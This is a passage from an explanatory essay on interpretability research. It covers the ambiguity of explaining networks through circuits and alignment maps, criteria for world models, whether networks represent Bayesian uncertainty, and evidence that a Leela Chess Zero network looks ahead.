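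The three-module structure also leaves the size of each module open. We can move the boundaries until the action selector contains nearly the whole agent and the other two modules only pass information to it. Armstrong points out that this is almost exactly the indifferent planner. This division is also simpler than a sensible one, because nobody has to specify where one module ends and the next begins. If the preferences module contains everything instead, we get the greedy planner or its negation.

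Armstrong would exclude such divisions by adding *structural assumptions*, which extend the idea of a normative assumption to beliefs and other internal parts. One is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. A driver who hears that a road has closed updates their beliefs at once, but may love the sea for decades. For people, the assumptions could be quite specific, such as that red faces and shouting indicate anger. Someone has to supply them, because observation reveals at most the mechanism. Armstrong hopes an algorithm will need only a few to sort a brain into plausible modules. He also accepts that preferences, beliefs and biases may be so entangled that even extensive examples would not separate them.

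A commenter asked whether preferences are part of the agent at all. They might be a function that only observers compute from many of the agent's internal quantities. Even perfectly labelled source code would then contain nothing called "preferences". Someone replied that preferences, once carefully defined, might still turn out to be a natural way of interpreting an agent.

Another comment defends the division as useful. When two hockey teams change ends for the second period, an observer who has described the players' aims separately only has to swap which goal each team attacks. Armstrong again answers that a division that is easy for people may not be simple for a system without their theory of mind, but he thinks it might be, and that the question is worth investigating empirically.

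### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even before anyone tries to label beliefs or preferences, a list of weights doesn't explain what a network computes. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for a simple algorithm that does, and for the parts of the network that carry it out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's usual criteria identify a single explanation.

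They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every *circuit*, meaning a subset of its units and connections. For each circuit, they deleted everything else and tested whether what remained still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so without error. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value matched the unit's activation. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings, 45,543 in total.

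Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

The test in this case is an *interchange intervention*. An experimenter runs the network on one input but replaces the activations of some units with the activations those units have on another input. If the units stand for a variable in the algorithm, the output should match what the algorithm would give if that variable's value were replaced in the same way.

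Suppose the network is processing (1, 0), for which XOR is 1, and we replace the activations of a group of units with the ones they have on (1, 1). If the units stand for "at least one input is 1", the output should stay at 1, because this is true of both inputs. If they stand for "only the first input is 1", the output should change to 0, because this is false of (1, 1). The same group cannot pass both tests, but one group in a network can pass the first while another group passes the second. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways of matching units to variables that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

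Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for searches that began with algorithms. The counts for circuits are too low, because Méloux and colleagues had to skip the largest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

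These totals overstate the disagreement because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. There are therefore fewer distinct algorithms than the 45,543 readings. The more important finding for separating a model from an inference procedure is that two different algorithms passed the same causal test.

Networks trained on richer tasks may have fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their tasks are far simpler than a large language model's, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale would have to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

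They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. It may not, if it predicts what the network does and helps engineers control it. Uniqueness still matters to someone who wants to extract the model and use it with a different inference procedure. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not settle which one was correct, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation that describes a completely different algorithm.

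### When the alignment map does the work

Both XOR algorithms could pass because the experimenters were free to choose which units stood for which variables. An *alignment map* specifies this choice. The simplest map assigns units to variables directly. A more general map first uses a reversible function to convert a layer's activations into new quantities, then assigns those to variables. To intervene using the general map, the experimenter converts the activations, replaces some of the new quantities and converts the result back into activations.

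Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the function can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
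- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the theorem holds. Since no layer loses information, the map can recover the whole input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. The map can also turn the result of any replacement into activations that make the network produce the algorithm's output, because every output is reachable. The map itself can therefore carry out the algorithm's computation. Sutter and colleagues do not make the comparison, but such a map resembles the constant inference procedure, which fits any model because its result does not depend on the model.

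Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on real networks, because a proof that such a map exists does not show that anyone could find one. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of items and reports whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. With a linear map, the algorithm that first checks each pair fitted much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but with a more powerful non-linear map it fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The evidence about where the network did each step therefore depended on the choice of map. The most complex map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

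Another task used language models from the Pythia family. Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. A non-linear map could still align the algorithm with smaller models, and it aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size.

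Restricting the map to linear functions restored some of the test's value. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to solve the task around training step 3,000. A complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. A high score from a linear map is therefore some evidence about the model, since the score could have been low.

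But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues are somewhat inclined to trust the linear result, but say they cannot justify this formally. They recommend deciding case by case.

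Another check is to test the map on new examples. Non-linear maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but the learned map failed when the training and test sentences used different names. A map that had found how the model represents the giver's position should arguably have worked for any name. Neither check would help with the diagnostic network's two constants, because the network uses both in exactly the same way.

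### What counts as having a model?

Experimenters can at least rule out trivial cases by looking inside the network. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose criteria for saying that a network represents the state of the world, such as the position of the pieces on a game board. They require evidence from inside the network because they would not say that a lookup table has a model of tic-tac-toe, even if it predicted every position.

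| Criterion | Requirement | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | A simple function, such as a linear one, recovers the state from the activations | A complicated function that works out the state itself |
| Learned | No equally simple function recovers the state from the input | A state that the input already contained |
| Emergent | No equally simple function recovers the state from the output | A state that the network was trained to report |
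| Causal | Changing the representation changes the output in the way the state predicts | A representation that the network never uses |

A *probe* is a function that experimenters train to recover information from activations. Simple probes can find a surprising amount in raw data. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear record of some relations, such as which capital belongs to which country, so a network given those counts may not have worked the relations out itself. When it is unclear whether two functions are equally simple, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest replacing the trained layers with a random function as a control. If a probe does equally well on the random function, its success is little evidence of what the network learned. This control is useful because Sutter and colleagues' maps did well even on untrained models.

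Their clearest example is a network that Radford and colleagues (2017) trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when the experimenters fixed this unit at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1. The unit meets the causal criterion, although it does not determine the next character by itself.

A network can meet these criteria without having a complete or consistent model. A network that plays the board game Othello has an internal record of the board, but it also relies on brittle rules of thumb. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add that a general-purpose system may have such a record only for some kinds of input.

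Their definition is also narrower than the one used for the diagnostic network. It concerns the current state of the world, in that example whether the patient is ill, and the network's estimate of that state is a result of inference. The criteria do not cover where the network stores the prior or the reliability of the tests.

### Networks that match Bayesian answers

A related dispute concerns networks that learn to handle uncertainty without being taught about probability. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, trained ordinary networks on nine tasks from psychology experiments. In one task, the network estimates the value of a stimulus from two groups of noisy input units, and each group's reliability varies from trial to trial. After each trial, the network received only the true value, not the correct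 probabilities, yet its estimates came close to the Bayesian ones.

The networks also performed well in conditions they hadn't been trained on. Orhan and Ma trained one on just 50 examples in which the two groups were equally reliable. When they then made one group more reliable, the network correctly gave that group more weight, and its error was only 10.9% above the minimum.

A good estimate does not by itself show that a network represents its uncertainty. Suppose two cues have reliabilities of 4 and 1, measured as the inverse of their variance. The best estimate weights them 0.8 and 0.2. Reliabilities of 1 and 0.25 give the same weights, but the resulting estimate is much less certain. This difference changes how much weight a third cue should get. If its reliability is 5, its weight should be 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

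Orhan and Ma based a test on this fact. They froze the hidden layer of a network trained on two cues and connected it to a new network that also received a third cue. The combined network weighted all three cues almost optimally, so the frozen layer must have carried information about uncertainty as well as about the estimate.

In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) object that a layer that only copies its inputs would pass the same test. The inputs contain everything needed to work out the uncertainty, so the new network could do all the inference itself. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore also require the layer to discard whatever does not affect the posterior.

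In the diagnostic network, if exactly one of the two tests is positive, the probability of disease is 0.10 whichever test it is. A layer that represents only the posterior would therefore not reveal which test was positive, but a copy of the inputs would.

Kalburge and Lengyel trained one set of probes to recover the posterior from the hidden layer and another to recover the inputs. For comparison, they built a "copycat" network that copied its inputs and another whose hidden layer encoded the posterior by design. On two of Orhan and Ma's tasks, the trained networks contained good information about the posterior but kept about as much of the input as the copycat did. When tested outside their training range, some estimated the value well but treated every estimate as equally certain.

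Networks with less memory might have to be more selective about what they keep. Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks with only 13 hidden units to track a moving quantity through 40 noisy measurements. The best method for this task, a *Kalman filter*, updates a running estimate instead of storing all the measurements. The networks discarded some information about the past, but much less than the filter, and probes recovered the posterior less well from them than from either comparison network. This remained true with only five units. *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025) reports similar results for the two simpler tasks. Some networks in that study began to compress their inputs early in training, then stopped as the posterior became easier to recover.

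Requiring a network to discard information is a demanding standard, since a doctor who has worked out the probability of disease may still remember which test was positive. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore allow a weaker standard, under which a layer may keep its inputs as long as a linear readout can extract the posterior by itself. The trained networks did not consistently meet that standard either. Kalburge and Lengyel stress that both standards apply to particular groups of units, since some, such as those in the eye, have to preserve their input.

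Their results weaken the case for inferring internal probabilities from near-Bayesian answers. But even finding those probabilities in a network would leave its model ambiguous. Exact inference and the even-prior procedure produce the same posterior, so a layer that contained only the posterior would fit both.

### Does a chess network look ahead?

Chess offers a case in which looking inside has provided more definite evidence. A player may choose a strong move by recognising patterns on the board or by working out what would happen next. Traditional chess programs use a separate search to examine future positions, but Ruoss and colleagues showed in 2024 that a neural network can play at close to grandmaster level without one. The network's moves alone do not show whether it reads them directly from a very rich evaluation of positions or uses a simpler evaluation and searches internally.

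Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. They switched off the engine's separate search. The network alone, choosing each move in a single pass through its 15 layers, had a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move.

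The network stores separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test this directly. They made a small change to the board that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed board, and copied one square's activations into a run on the original board. To avoid detecting only simple pattern recognition, they chose changes that affected the strong network much more than the weak one.

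Replacing the tenth-layer activations on the destination square of the player's *next* move, two turns ahead, reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding those directly involved in the first move or the altered position, had an average effect of 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often carried information from the later move's destination to the first move's destination. Its strength is one of about 1.5 million such values, and setting it to zero reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other parts of the network followed how particular pieces move and appeared to help it work out the consequences of a later move. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in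 positions where the network found a single best line.

This evidence is less vulnerable to Sutter and colleagues' objection because the alignment could not be adjusted to fit the result. The network's final layer scores each move using only the squares where it starts and ends. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that earlier layers also store future moves on those moves' squares, and tested that guess, which could have been wrong.

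The interventions make it hard to explain these puzzle solutions by pattern recognition alone. They do not show how much look-ahead contributes to the network's play in general, and Jenner and colleagues say the network may not look ahead in every position. Their selection of puzzles favoured sacrifices that the opponent immediately captures. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were weaker when the reply landed on a different square. Jenner and colleagues were also not certain why the squares involved in the opponent's reply mattered so little.

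A full search also compares alternatives instead of following just one promising line. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz found evidence that it considers several possible sequences of moves too, although this varies greatly with the position.

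Even a complete account of a chess program's search would not rule out the earlier description, in which the program negates every score and picks the move with the lowest result. We reject that description because we know the rules of chess and what the engineers trained the network to do.

An algorithm found inside a network also may not determine the network's choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move retained only a residual probability, to find out whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. According to its subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead".
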